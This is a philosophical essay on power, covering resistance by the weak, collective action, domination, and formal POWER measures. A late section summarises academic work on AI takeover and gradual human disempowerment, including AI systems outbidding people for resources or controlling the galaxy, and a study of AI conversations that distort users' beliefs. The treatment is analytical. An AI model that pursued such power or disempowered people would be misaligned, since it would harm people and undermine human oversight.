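Scott thought that subordinates who look resigned are often resisting where their superiors cannot see. In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), John Gaventa, who had studied with Lukes, described resignation that seemed genuine in the Clear Fork Valley, in the Appalachians on the Tennessee-Kentucky border. A British company had bought most of the land around 1890 for its coal. About eighty years later, the company still owned it, the people living there were still poor, and few of them had complained in public.

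Gaventa used archives, election results and interviews to find out why. He argued that the company had first won the open conflicts. Miners in the region struck in the early 1930s, and the coal operators and local officials defeated them with evictions, hunger and violence. After that, people had good reason to keep quiet, since many depended on the company or its allies for both a job and a house. Gaventa thought that over the years expecting to lose became a habit, until many people no longer considered whether things could be different.

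The habit extended even to the miners' union. In 1969 Joseph Yablonski stood against the union's president, Tony Boyle, whom he accused of corruption. Miners in the area voted heavily for Boyle. They did so again when the union reran the election in 1972, although hired killers had murdered Yablonski, his wife and his daughter. Gaventa pointed to the miners' dependence on the union, which controlled their pensions, and to a loyalty that went back to earlier struggles, rather than concluding that they were happy with Boyle.

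To tell quiescence from contentment, he looked at what people did when the pressure on them eased. In the 1970s new community groups, with some outside help, gave residents a chance to speak out, and some began to challenge strip mining and the low taxes on the company's land. This suggests that they had not been content before, but the test is not decisive, because organisers can change people's minds as well as free them to speak.

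Scott later criticised Gaventa for taking too much silence at face value. They disagree about what the weak think, and the answer may well vary from place to place, but they agree on much of what the weak can do. Like the villagers, the people of the valley had effective options, and many took the obvious one of moving away. Neither group had been able to change who controlled the land.

### Withdrawing obedience

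In Sedaka and in the Clear Fork Valley, the weak greatly outnumbered the strong. In the 1540s, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie wondered why whole nations, which also outnumber their rulers, put up with a tyrant. A tyrant, he wrote, has "no other power than the power they give him". He has only two eyes and two hands, and his subjects supply everything else he uses against them. La Boétie argued that they do not need to fight him, because he will fall if they stop obeying.

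La Boétie gave three explanations for why people keep obeying. They grow used to servitude, rulers distract them with spectacles, and a chain of people profits from obeying: half a dozen favourites around the tyrant, six hundred under them, and six thousand under those. Newman, in *‘Critique will be the art of voluntary inservitude’*, concludes from La Boétie's argument that all power is "essentially an illusion" of our own making.

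The tyrant depends on his subjects together but hardly at all on any one of them, as the landlord does on his tenants. If one subject refuses to pay his taxes, the thousands who still obey can put him in prison. The tyrant's power over that subject consists of the others' obedience, which the subject cannot withdraw. Newman is right that the tyrant would be helpless if everybody stopped obeying at once, but his power over each subject is real while the others obey.

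The American political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of nonviolent action on La Boétie's idea. According to Martin's summary in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989), rulers need authority, workers, skills, materials and the ability to punish, all of which they get from people who cooperate. Subjects can therefore bring a ruler down by refusing to cooperate. Sharp did not think this was easy. He gave several reasons why people obey, including fear, habit, self-interest and lack of confidence, and he held that grumbling changes nothing unless people also act.

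Martin admires Sharp but thinks that dividing people into rulers and subjects leaves out too much. Factory workers could in principle walk out together and start production somewhere else, but the new site probably belongs to someone who will call the police, and the old company will hire new workers. The workers may also differ in pay, skill, sex and ethnic group, and the management may have done some of them favours. In a bureaucracy, almost everyone is both a boss and a subordinate, so it is hard to say who should withdraw obedience from whom. McGuinness (1993), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, argues that in several important ways men's power over women does not rest on consent. If so, women may have no consent to withdraw.

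Martin still considers Sharp's theory far more useful to activists than theories of social structure. That seems fair, because someone planning a boycott needs to know which groups the ruler relies on, and she may not learn that from a theory of capitalism.

Even a group with no internal divisions can fail. Dowding made this point in *Rational Choice and Political Power* (1991), using the theory of *collective action*, which deals with cases where people would all gain by acting together but each would rather leave it to the others. Suppose forty tenants face a rent increase that will cost each £1,000 over the next year. The landlord has a loan to repay and will give in if at least thirty of them withhold their rent. Withholding rent costs a tenant £200 in fees and legal advice, whether or not the strike succeeds. If it does succeed, all forty keep the old rent, including those who went on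 paying.

A successful strike would save the building £40,000 at a cost of at most £8,000. But a tenant's own decision matters only if exactly 29 of the other 39 join. Call the probability of this *q*. If she thinks only of her own money, she should join when

£1,000 × *q* > £200,

which means that *q* has to be more than 20 per cent. If the others make up their minds separately and are all equally likely to join, *q* is never more than about 14.5 per cent. On average she would therefore gain at most £145 by joining, and pay £200 for it. The same is true of every other tenant, so nobody strikes and everyone pays the increase.

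People do organise rent strikes, because they care about their neighbours or what their neighbours will think of them. They also find practical ways round the problem, such as a pledge that binds nobody until thirty people have signed. This removes the risk of striking and losing, though some will still hope that others sign first. Emerson's four remedies for inequality include joining together, but he says little about how hard it can be.

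It would be Dowding's blame fallacy to conclude that the landlord must have made the tenants weak. But often someone is making the problem worse. If the landlord evicts the first tenant who knocks on doors with a pledge, organising becomes riskier for everyone else. The evictions in Appalachia in the 1930s would have had this effect.

The forty tenants would have the power to keep their rent down if they could organise. They are not failing to use a power they already have, because power belongs to agents, and forty people who cannot coordinate are not yet an agent. But each tenant does now have a small amount of power to help the group organise.

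### Master and slave

Talking this way about the powers of the weak can seem morally obtuse. A slave who breaks his hoe and a master who sells the slave's children both bring about outcomes, so both have power. Using the same word for both may hide what is wrong with slavery.

Fraser (1981), in *Foucault on Modern Power*, made this kind of charge against Foucault. In his histories of prisons and sexuality, Foucault had set aside whether power was legitimate to describe how it worked. Fraser thought this helped him find power in classrooms and clinics as well as in governments. But he also called modern power "domination" and urged people to resist it. "Why is struggle preferable to submission?" she asked. If he had given up all moral standards, he had no reason to take sides. She could find no new standards in his work. And if he was quietly relying on the liberal ideas of rights and human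 dignity, he was using ideas he had himself described as tools of domination.

Fraser traced the trouble to Foucault's use of the word "power" for too many things. He used it for a science's rules about what counts as evidence. These rules constrain scientists, but there could be no science without some such rules, so we cannot object to them just because they constrain people. He also used it for forcing information out of people. We could do without much of that, and there is plenty to object to in it. Fraser accepted that every social practice involves power of some sort, but denied that this makes all power morally equal. She recommended returning to the distinctions that Weber and his followers had drawn between authority, force, violence and domination.

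Foucault drew his own distinction in the January 1984 interview, three years after her article. He said that people in relations of power can usually modify or even reverse them. In a *state of domination*, these relations have become fixed and lopsided, and the weaker side has very little freedom. His example was marriage in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A wife had some power, since she could deceive her husband, get money out of him or refuse him sex. But she was still dominated, because these tricks never reversed the situation.

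This answers part of Fraser's criticism, since it lets us say that the master dominates the slave and not the reverse. It does not explain why domination is bad. Foucault said in the same interview that people should try to relate to each other with as little domination as possible, but a critic can still ask why.

Wolf, in *Foucault's Ethics of Power*, defends Foucault against similar objections by Jürgen Habermas, Charles Taylor and Michael Walzer. Walzer had complained that Foucault left no principled way to distinguish the Soviet Gulag from a Western prison system. Wolf argues that Foucault's criticism gets its force from his account of power. People usually picture power as a law imposed from above and freedom as an escape from that law, so they cannot recognise newer forms of control that work through training and observation, and their resistance misses its target. Foucault can therefore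 help someone who already objects to being controlled, but Fraser wanted to know why that objection is justified. Newman comes closer to an answer when he reads Foucault as committed above all to freedom. On that reading, domination is bad because it takes freedom away. I don't think Foucault needed a more elaborate standard, but he did need to rely on one openly.

The claim that any agent able to act has some power contains no moral standard, and it doesn't need one. A pensioner with £50 and a billionaire both have some money, and nobody thinks that saying so excuses the difference between them.

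In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young listed powerlessness as one of five forms of oppression. She called people powerless when others exercise power over them and they exercise none over others. She mainly meant workers who have to take orders and hardly ever have the right to give them. A hospital cleaner, for example, has little chance to develop her skills at work and no say in how the hospital runs. Even in a shop, people may treat her with less respect than they would a doctor.

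Young used "powerless" to describe a lack of authority. Taken literally, the word conflicts with what Scott found, because the cleaner can always leave an unpleasant manager's office until last. But the manager can openly tell the cleaner when to come in, while she has to influence him secretly, and he can stop her if he notices. The cleaner does have some power, but we learn much more about her job from knowing that she is powerless in Young's sense.

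### Nobody to blame

A cleaner can at least name the manager as the person in charge. In John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath*, a tenant farmer wants to know whom to shoot for knocking down his house. The tractor driver blames the bank, which takes orders from the East, and then says, "Maybe there's nobody to shoot." The title of *Nobody to Shoot?* comes from this scene. In the paper, the political scientist Clarissa Hayward and Steven Lukes debate whether power always belongs to somebody.

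Lukes thinks it matters because we use the concept of power partly to decide whom to hold responsible. Landlords who turn away black tenants have power over them, and so do officials who could ease a housing shortage but don't, even if they never intended any harm. But when thousands of families move to the suburbs, each for its own reasons, and the city they leave can no longer pay for decent services, Lukes would call the result structural rather than an effect of power.

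Hayward objects that people made these structures and could change them. From the start of its mortgage programme until the early 1960s, the Federal Housing Administration insured the mortgages on nearly a third of new housing in the United States, and less than 2 per cent of those mortgages went to African Americans. The officials who ran the programme clearly had power over black families. The agency no longer discriminates, but white families who bought houses in that period gained an interest in protecting property values, and suburbs still use zoning rules to keep out cheaper housing. The harm continues even where nobody now involved is a bigot. Hayward argues that students of power will miss this harm if they look only for culprits. She adopts Young's idea of *political responsibility*, by which people who contribute to an injustice without being to blame for it share an obligation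 to help change it.

Lukes replies that we can study and reform structures without calling them powerful. He also worries that officials will use structures as an excuse. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, said that under the Constitution state and local officials were the first responders. A Michigan sheriff refused when his governor asked him to wait for a formal request before sending help. His refusal makes it harder to believe other officials who say they had no choice.

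If power is an ability of agents, Lukes has the stronger argument about how to use the word, since a zoning rule cannot decide to do anything. But Hayward's cases usually involve agents who could act otherwise. The voters of a suburb, for example, could change the rule together, though none of them could change it alone. Like the forty tenants, they may find this hard to organise, but they have little reason to try, whereas the tenants have more.

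Linking power to responsibility also creates a risk for the weak. If displaced families have some power, someone may tell them to solve their own problem. Something like this happened in New Orleans, where rents had nearly doubled and the federal emergency agency was closing its trailer camps. A spokesman said, "It's the individual's responsibility to go out and find what's suitable for them." But people's responsibility depends on how much difference they could make and how much they would have to sacrifice. A family that might find a flat if it spent everything it had is not responsible for the shortage of flats. Hayward says that even if some residents of poor districts manage to find decent homes, neither she nor Lukes would conclude that nobody there is dominated.

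### Dominated people who have some power

*Domination* is a lasting, one-sided relation of power in which the weaker party has little room to change the terms. Under this definition, the weaker party can still have some power. The planters in Sedaka could delay the farmers' work, and the wives in Foucault's example could get money out of their husbands, but the farmers and the law still set the terms.

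An agent can be the weaker party without being dominated. After the printing firm buys its new presses, it has more power over the technician than she has over it, but she can leave and earn the same wage elsewhere within three weeks. A slave who leaves becomes a fugitive, and the law helps his master recapture him. The technician might also be dominated if one person owned every firm in town.

Slaves who can work can also work badly, by picking slowly or breaking tools, but their master can tolerate this for years. Their power threatens his position only when they can use it to change the terms they work under.

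Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had slowed their work and run away for generations without ending slavery. In August 1791 they rose together and burned hundreds of plantations. Two years later the French commissioners in the colony declared them free, partly because France was by then at war with Spain and Britain and the commissioners needed them as soldiers.

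## Do achievement and technology enlarge the power within an agent's reach?

The rebels of Saint-Domingue gained power partly because France came to need them as soldiers. More often, people gain power by learning a skill, building something or getting a better tool. If such achievements accumulate, people should on the whole have become more powerful over the centuries, and there are good reasons to think they have.

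### What a tool or a skill changes

Some inventions let people bring about outcomes that nobody could bring about before. Until the telephone was invented in the 1870s, no one could talk to a friend in another town without travelling there. Other achievements make success more likely. For example, a year's practice might raise a beginner archer's chance of hitting the target when she shoots, P(hit | she shoots), from 0.1 to 0.6.

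A tool can also make an outcome easier to achieve. The tenant could always clean her sheets by scrubbing them for an afternoon, but with a washing machine she can read a book in the meantime. If Harsanyi was right that how much power an agent has depends partly on what she must give up to use it, the machine gives her more power over her sheets, even if they come out no cleaner.

Sometimes people discover an option they had all along. Oranges and lemons could cure scurvy long before the naval surgeon James Lind tested them on sick sailors in 1747. Similarly, the paralysed man already had some control over his neurons, and the tone that let him hear them firing helped him discover it.

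Having more abilities usually opens more courses of action. *Are Abilities Dispositions?* gives the example of someone who can't ride a bicycle and so can't sensibly consider cycling to work. The paper contrasts abilities, which tend to stay with a person from one situation to the next, with opportunities, which depend on the situation. Skills also last better than many other advantages. Someone who has learned to swim can do it in any lake, for example, but a telephone works only within range of a signal.

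### The locked safe

Suppose a woman inherits a locked safe with £20,000 in it. The lock opens to a sequence of three numbers, each from 0 to 99, so there are a million combinations, and nobody knows the right one.

Like the tenant who did not know her new door code, she could easily make the right movements but cannot open the safe at will. Both cases fit Gilabert's definition in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, which says that agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it happens.

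She has only a little *accessible power*, which is power that an agent can use with the knowledge, means and position it has. If each attempt takes ten seconds, she could try every combination in about 116 days without sleep. In a five-hour afternoon she could make 1,800 attempts, which gives her a 0.18 per cent chance of opening the safe. If she then finds the combination on a slip of paper in a drawer, she can open the safe in ten seconds. The slip increases her accessible power without changing the lock or her physical abilities.

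Alex Turner, who helped devise the POWER measure, has proposed a way to take this into account. In a short talk under the name TurnTrout, he imagined a person whom a dozen soldiers are about to shoot. Turner thinks there is probably some strange sequence of twitches that would disable any soldier who saw it, much as flashing lights can cause a seizure in someone with epilepsy. A perfect planner would start with those twitches and then pursue its goals, so the person's POWER is high. But no human could work out the sequence, and anyone would call the person nearly powerless.

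Turner suggests measuring an agent's accessible power by how well its own way of deciding would do. We imagine giving the agent one goal after another, letting it use the information it has to choose what to do, and averaging the results. In the formula for POWER, this means replacing *V*(*s*), what the best plan could be expected to achieve, with *V*ᴬ(*s*), what we could expect if the agent chose its plan by its own method, *A*. No method can beat the best plan, so accessible power can never be greater than POWER.

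The woman at the four-outcome panel had a POWER of 4/5, assuming she would press the right button for whichever temperature she wanted. If the buttons have no labels and she gets only one press, she is equally likely to get each temperature, and her average reward is 1/2, the same as if all four buttons left the room cold. Labelling the buttons raises her accessible power from 1/2 to 4/5 without changing the wiring.

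Turner's audience raised two difficulties. Ben Pace asked how we could tell which plans a person can find. Turner suggested limiting how much information the agent has or how long it can search, but admitted he had no clean answer. Rob Miles asked whether an agent shut in a box already has whatever power it would have outside, if it can think of a good plan for getting out.

Turner conceded part of this, saying that an agent with consistent beliefs cannot expect its power to rise on average, because it has already allowed for everything it expects to happen. If the woman thinks there is an even chance that the slip is in the drawer, she should already put her chance of opening the safe tonight at about 50 per cent. Looking in the drawer will move that chance close to either 100 per cent or zero, but the average is still about 50 per cent.

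This rules out predictable growth in power only if we count everything an agent could eventually do. If we instead count what an agent can do within a fixed time, its power can grow even when it fully expects the growth. The woman cannot open the safe within a minute on Monday, but she can on Tuesday, when she has the slip in her hand.

### Energy per person

The same comparison works for whole societies. Everything needed to make a telephone was already in the ground during the last ice age, but nobody then could have made one within a lifetime. No one has measured all the power that people have gained since, though the historian Ian Morris has estimated something related to it. In *The Measure of Civilization* (2013), he works out how much energy people captured per head as food, fuel and raw materials. These are some of his figures for the most developed part of the West, which for him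 begins in south-west Asia and ends up in the United States:

| Date | Kilocalories per person per day |
|---|---|
| 14,000 BCE | 4,000 |
| About the year 1 | 31,000 |
| 700 | 25,000 |
| 1800 | 38,000 |
| 1900 | 92,000 |
| 2000 | 230,000 |

An adult eats over 2,000 kilocalories a day, so the ice-age figure covers little beyond food and firewood. By 2000 the figure was nearly sixty times as high, and most of the increase came in the previous two centuries. In the most developed part of the East, Morris's figure rises from 36,000 in 1800 to 104,000 in 2000.

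Growth on this scale has almost certainly given people more power over things like how warm they are and how far they can travel. But energy is a resource, and equating it with power would repeat the vehicle fallacy. A lamp that gives the same light for a seventh of the electricity lowers the total without taking anything away from the person reading under it. The total also includes energy used to bomb a hospital as well as energy used to heat one. The older figures are rough, since there are no written records from 14,000 BCE. Above all, the figures are averages. The Roman figure covers both senators and slaves, and a slave who stoked a bathhouse furnace did not gain much power from the heat.

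### Options that achievements close

Most achievements also require people to give up something else they could have done. A woman who spends fifteen years becoming a surgeon will probably never be a concert violinist. She has given up powers she might have acquired, but she can now operate on people. A newborn baby has more possible lives ahead of it but can't yet operate on anyone or play the violin. So power isn't the number of different lives still open to someone. If it were, nobody would have more power than a newborn, and we would all lose power every time we made a decision.

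Whole populations can lose skills too. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) do not think someone is any less empowered if she no longer knows how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. That seems right for getting to places, since satellite navigation works under cloud and takes less learning. However, she now relies on equipment that a government runs and could switch off. In Emerson's terms, she has become more dependent, so the government has gained power over her while she has gained power over where she ends up.

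An agent can even gain power by giving up an option. Turner mentions an example in the discussion below Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the first to swerve loses. If one driver tears off his steering wheel and the other sees him do it, the other has to swerve or crash. The first driver has only one option left, but he has settled who will swerve. If both drivers do this, they crash. The first driver has lost power if we measure it by counting options, and he has in fact lost power over most things, but he has gained it over the outcome he cared about.

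### Whose power grows?

Lind tested oranges and lemons as a treatment for scurvy in 1747, but the Royal Navy did not generally issue lemon juice to its ships until 1795. In 1760 people could, in a sense, cure scurvy, but a sailor halfway across the Atlantic could not if his captain had brought no fruit.

Peter Morriss has two terms for this difference. A person's *ability* is what she could do across a range of circumstances, and her *ableness* is what she can do in her actual circumstances, with the money and equipment she has. In one of his examples, poor people can chew caviar as well as rich people can, so they have the ability to live on it, but they lack the ableness because they can't afford it. The sailor likewise had the ability to swallow lemon juice.

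Education and practice mainly add to people's abilities. Whether they also add to ableness depends on what else people need in order to use those abilities. If a hundred people train as pilots and there are jobs for ten, all hundred have the ability to fly an airliner, but ninety will not get the chance. Training another hundred would give more people the ability but make it harder for each pilot to use it.

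Money works in a similar way. In *Power, Capability and Ableness* (2008), Keith Dowding argues that the power money gives people depends on how it is distributed. Suppose twenty families want the ten flats in a building and the ten richest get them. If everyone's income doubles and nobody builds more flats, the rents will rise and the same ten families will live there. The other ten can buy more food and clothes than before, but they are no closer to getting a flat.

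Sociologists make a related distinction about groups. The encyclopedia entry *collective and distributive power* explains that Talcott Parsons distinguished distributive power, which A has over B, from collective power, which A and B have together. *Studying power*, on the website Who Rules America, defines collective power as a group's capacity to achieve its common goals. A thousand people who dig a canal can water fields that none of them could have watered alone, so the canal increases their collective power without necessarily taking anything from anyone.

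But the canal does not show how much each digger has gained. In *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?*, Read (2011) says that Parsons made the fullest case that a society's total power can grow, but that he never explained how the growth reaches individuals. Parsons assumed that a society would use its collective power for collective goals. Read objects that a privileged group can present its own goals as everyone's, and that what Parsons describes could happen as easily in an oligarchy as in a democracy.

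The sociologist Michael Mann, in the first volume of *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), explained why collective power so often produces distributive power. When many people work together, some of them have to coordinate the rest, deciding who digs where and whose field gets water first. The coordinators can use their position to control the others, who find it hard to organise without them. Drawing on Mann and others, Domhoff (2012), in *An Invitation to a Four-Network Theory of Power*, describes a history in which people first gained collective power through cooperation, and distributive power came much later. On this account, the same project may bring the digger water and put him under someone else's control. Whether he has more power overall depends on how much water he gets and whether he could go back to farming without it.

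### When people want different things

Even if everyone shared equally in a society's growth, they would not all gain more power over everything, because people often want incompatible outcomes. Some writers have concluded that the total amount of power never grows. Read finds this idea in ancient Javanese culture, which held that the universe contained a fixed amount of power, and in the work of the political scientist Robert Gilpin. Gilpin accepted that two states can both become richer, but thought that one could become more powerful only if the other became less so. Benedict Anderson, the scholar of Indonesia from whom Read takes the Javanese example, suspected that until the Industrial Revolution even Europeans thought the amount of power was fixed.

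One person can surely gain power without another losing any. If two people learn to cook, neither takes anything from the other. This can be true even of power over people. Read cites David Baldwin's point that A and B can each become better able to influence the other. When two countries start trading, for example, each gains the power to hurt the other by stopping. Morriss thought that power as such is never constant-sum, though he allowed that in some circumstances one person can gain it only when another loses it.

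Mathematicians call a game *constant-sum* if the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so that one can do better only if another does worse. Stavrianos, working with Turner, extended POWER to games with several players and asked what happens in games like these. On the extended definition, we hold fixed the way the other players play, and ask how well player *i* could do in response:

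POWER of *i* = E[max over *a* of *u*(*a*)].

Here *u*(*a*) is the reward *i* can expect from action *a*, given how the others play, and E averages over the goals *i* might have.

The players' POWERs in a constant-sum game can add up to more than the constant, although Turner says he expected the total to equal it. Stavrianos's example is a game of chess between two beginners, in which winning counts as 1 and losing as −1. Each plays so badly that the other could easily win by playing the best possible reply, so both POWERs are close to 1. Their total is therefore close to 2, even though the rewards in any one game add up to 0.

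The general result holds because no player's average reward can be higher than the best that player could have achieved. The players' POWERs must therefore add up to at least the total of their rewards, which is the constant. The two totals are equal only in a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

So when people become more skilled, their total power over a contested outcome tends to fall. As two beginners improve, each loses the power to exploit the other's mistakes. We can easily forget this and assume that two people who have both improved must both have gained power.

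One side can lose control even though both gain options. For example, two towns want the same meadow, Upton for a reservoir and Marley to keep for grazing. The owner will sell to whichever town makes the higher sealed bid, in whole thousands of pounds. At first Upton can afford up to £3,000 and Marley up to £2,000. Ten years later, Upton can afford up to £6,000 and Marley up to £8,000. We can score a town 1 if it gets the meadow and 0 if it doesn't, ignoring other uses of the money.

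| | At first | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Upton's highest possible bid | £3,000 | £6,000 |
| Marley's highest possible bid | £2,000 | £8,000 |
| Number of bids Upton could make, including £0 | 4 | 7 |
| Number of bids Marley could make, including £0 | 3 | 9 |
| Upton's POWER over the meadow, if both bid their highest | 1 | 0 |
| Marley's POWER over the meadow, if both bid their highest | 0 | 1 |

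At first, Upton can be certain of getting the meadow by bidding £3,000. Ten years later it has three more bids to choose from, but none of them will win if Marley bids £8,000. Upton still has a chance if Marley is careless. Suppose Marley bids only £4,000 and Upton bids £2,000. Upton could have won with £5,000, so its POWER is 1. Marley's is also 1, because its bid beats Upton's. The total is 2, as in the chess game, and it will go back to 1 as soon as Marley learns to bid properly.

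Upton can now afford a £6,000 school roof that it couldn't afford before, so its *absolute* power (what it can bring about when nobody opposes it) has grown. But its *relative* power (its power compared with that of others who want something different) has shrunk.

The loser of one contest may win a later one. Read discusses Mark Haugaard's argument that democratic elections increase everyone's combined power because the losers keep the right and the means to win next time. Read adds that this works only if the losers have a real chance of winning later. If Marley keeps getting richer faster than its rival, for example, it will win the next meadow too.

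### Artificial intelligence and human disempowerment

Some writers on artificial intelligence worry that humanity will end up in Upton's position. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will acquire a great deal of power, and asks whether people would then lose theirs. He points out that they would not necessarily, because one agent can gain power-to without another losing it. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may gain power-to by getting rich, but her patients also gain it by becoming healthier. However, if one agent dominates another, which Bales defines as having illegitimate power over it, the dominated agent is disempowered by definition.

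Still, Bales thinks that AI systems could disempower people by acquiring power-to if they took resources that people need, or used their power to reshape the world in ways that suit people badly. This might reduce people's capacity to make good lives, or their influence over where civilisation is heading. Bales calls the loss of that influence *disenfranchisement*, and it can happen without poverty. In one of his examples, humans keep most of the Earth's resources, while AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. People could live well in such a world and still have no say in most of what happened.

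Much depends on the systems' goals. A system whose goal is to give advice on one share purchase in the next minute does not need the resources of a galaxy. Bales expects the worst outcomes only if systems have goals that cover vast scales and long periods, and are capable enough to pursue them against human opposition. He considers the existing arguments for this speculative.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose power without any system trying to take it. Their reasoning resembles Emerson's account of dependence. They think economies and states have served people fairly well largely because neither could run without people. Workers receive about 60 per cent of US national income, and governments need citizens to pay taxes and fight. If machines could do all this better and more cheaply, firms and governments would have less reason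 to care what people wanted.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two forms that disempowerment could take. In *relative* disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps because they own shares or receive payments from the state, but have less and less influence over the economy. For example, if the economy grows to ten times its size while the part that people control falls from all of it to a fifth, they control twice as much as before but are outspent four to one. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet even their basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

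They compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools and media have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. The comparison is useful because it shows that people can become more capable and still be relatively disempowered.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that stories like this leave out how people would respond. In them, feedback only makes things worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that real people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, sometimes before the technology arrives. Borrowing an image from the historian Alex Roland, he says that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

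Jedlička is right that a forecast without conflict is hard to believe. But Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and resist. They argued that firms that profit from replacing people would use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would also weaken the means of resisting. Resistance can fail, too, as it did in Sedaka, where villagers resisted the combine harvesters in several ways but the combines stayed. Jedlička argues only that conflict could send events in many directions, which leaves open whether people would keep their power.

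There is some evidence about how people use AI systems now, though it bears on a narrower question. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, and two of their co-authors also helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude without reading the users' messages. They looked for signs that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really their own, or acting against their values. The most common severe risk, that of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risks received better ratings than average and became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not explain the increase, and note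 that the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

The study provides little evidence about whether people are losing abilities. It defines disempowerment by what happens to a user, so someone who lets Claude write a letter that misrepresents her views counts as disempowered even if she could still have written it herself. Single conversations also can't show whether people as a whole are losing influence over the economy or the state. A person could get excellent, undistorted advice from an AI system every day while firms stopped needing anyone to do her job.

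### When relative losses become absolute

People can gain absolute power while losing relative power, as Upton did. Whether they should mind depends on what they lose. Upton may reasonably prefer to be richer and do without the meadow if it was only going to be a reservoir for pleasure boats, but a larger budget for school roofs would not make up for losing the meadow if it contains the town's only spring.

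The same can happen to the tenant. Suppose she earns £2,000 a month and pays £800 in rent, which leaves her £1,200. Over ten years, new machines make her work more productive and her pay rises to £3,000. But the machines raise other people's incomes even more, and as those people move to the city and bid for flats, her rent rises to £2,400. She now has £600 left. Unless the other things she buys have become much cheaper, she can do less than before, even though her pay has risen by half and she has kept all her skills. Kulveit and colleagues describe absolute disempowerment in much the same way, with AI systems as the new bidders.

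A new tool or skill enlarges the accessible power of the people who can actually use it, provided that they don't give up more for it than they gain and that other people's gains don't deprive them of something they need. These conditions have mostly held for washing machines and lemon juice. They are least likely to hold for things in fixed supply, such as land, and for decisions that can go only one way. So we can't conclude that every achievement makes everyone more powerful, or that growth in a society's power must eventually reach all its members.

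## Does a definition that gives nearly everyone power still explain anything?

Saying that everyone involved had some power does little to explain why new machines made some people richer and caused others to lose their flats. Social scientists have often complained that the concept of power explains very little, and a definition that gives power to nearly everyone seems especially open to this complaint. But the complaint takes several forms, some much stronger than others.

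Suppose two factories stand on the same street, one baking bread and the other biscuits. Each has 300 workers, all members of the factory's own union, and each union has saved enough for six weeks of strike pay. One October, both unions ask for a 6 per cent pay rise, both employers refuse, and both unions strike. The bread union wins in nine days, but after six weeks the biscuit union's members go back to work without a rise.

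### What both unions have in common

Both unions had some power, as the ubiquity claim implies, so having some power cannot explain why only one won. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we have to find a relevant difference in what led up to them.

The difference here was in how much stock each factory had. Bread goes stale in a few days, so the bread factory soon had nothing to sell, and the supermarkets it supplied began to look for another baker. The biscuit factory had enough biscuits in stock to last eight weeks, two weeks longer than the union could hold out.

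The complaint is fair if we say only that each union had some power, but not if we say how much power each had, or over what. Every stone has mass, so to explain why one side of a pair of scales went down, we have to say how much mass each stone has, such as three kilograms on that side and one on the other. Similarly, the bread union could cut off its employer's income within days, while the biscuit union could not do so before its money ran out, and this difference explains the two results well.

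The encyclopedia article *Interpersonal Power* lists what we need to know to describe A's power over B adequately. Besides the two costs that Harsanyi considered, the list includes the power's *scope*, meaning the things that A can get B to do. The biscuit union's power had a narrower scope than the bread union's. It could not get a 6 per cent rise, but it might have got a new canteen if that would have cost its employer less than six weeks of disruption would.

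Power that nearly everyone has can still help explain things that are equally widespread. For example, nearly every employer pays supervisors, partly because workers nearly everywhere, unlike machines, can choose to slow down.

### The sleeping power of opium

Suppose someone says that the bread union won because it had more power. If their only evidence of that power is that the union won, they have explained nothing. Molière mocked this kind of explanation in *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), in which examiners ask a would-be doctor why opium puts people to sleep. He replies in comic Latin that it has a sleep-inducing power, whose nature is to dull the senses, and they applaud.

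We learn something from his answer, because it implies that opium makes people fall asleep, and not that doctors happen to give it to people who are already tired. But we don't learn what in the opium has this effect. Chemists could explain it better after they isolated morphine in the early nineteenth century, because they could then test a drug for morphine before anyone took it.

The French sociologist Bruno Latour made a more radical criticism in *The Powers of Association* (1986). His example was Amin Gemayel, then president of Lebanon, who officially had power over the country but was powerless in practice because few people obeyed him. When people do carry out a ruler's orders, they have their own reasons, and they often change the orders along the way. Latour concluded that power is a result of what all these people do, not the cause of it. We should therefore explain why people go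 along with a ruler, and his power cannot be the explanation.

Latour is right about part of the bread union's story. The union could shut the factory only because 300 people stayed away and the flour mill's drivers refused to cross the picket line. If half the members had gone to work, the union's leader would have been in Gemayel's position. The union's power depended on its members staying out, so it can't be what kept them out.

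But something can need explaining and still explain something else. A bridge holds up a lorry because its steel is strong, even though the steel's strength has its own explanation. Likewise, we can say the employer surrendered because the bakers would have kept sticking together, and still ask why they stuck together.

Whether such a definition explains anything depends on whether we can find out about an ability without waiting to see the result. In *Power*, Morriss and Pansardi treat power as a dispositional concept, like fragility. We can often tell that a glass is fragile from how thin it is, without dropping it.

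Similarly, for the factories, let *F* be the number of weeks for which a union can pay its members, and *S* the number of weeks for which the employer can go on selling from stock. A simple theory predicts that the union will win if *F* is greater than *S*. *F* was 6 for both unions, while *S* was less than 1 at the bread factory and 8 at the biscuit factory. Anyone could have worked this out before the strikes by reading the unions' accounts and checking the employers' stock.

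The theory could also have turned out to be wrong. We would have to give it up if unions with *F* greater than *S* won no more often than other unions. It also predicts that the biscuit union would do better in January if Christmas shoppers had left only two weeks' worth of biscuits in the warehouse.

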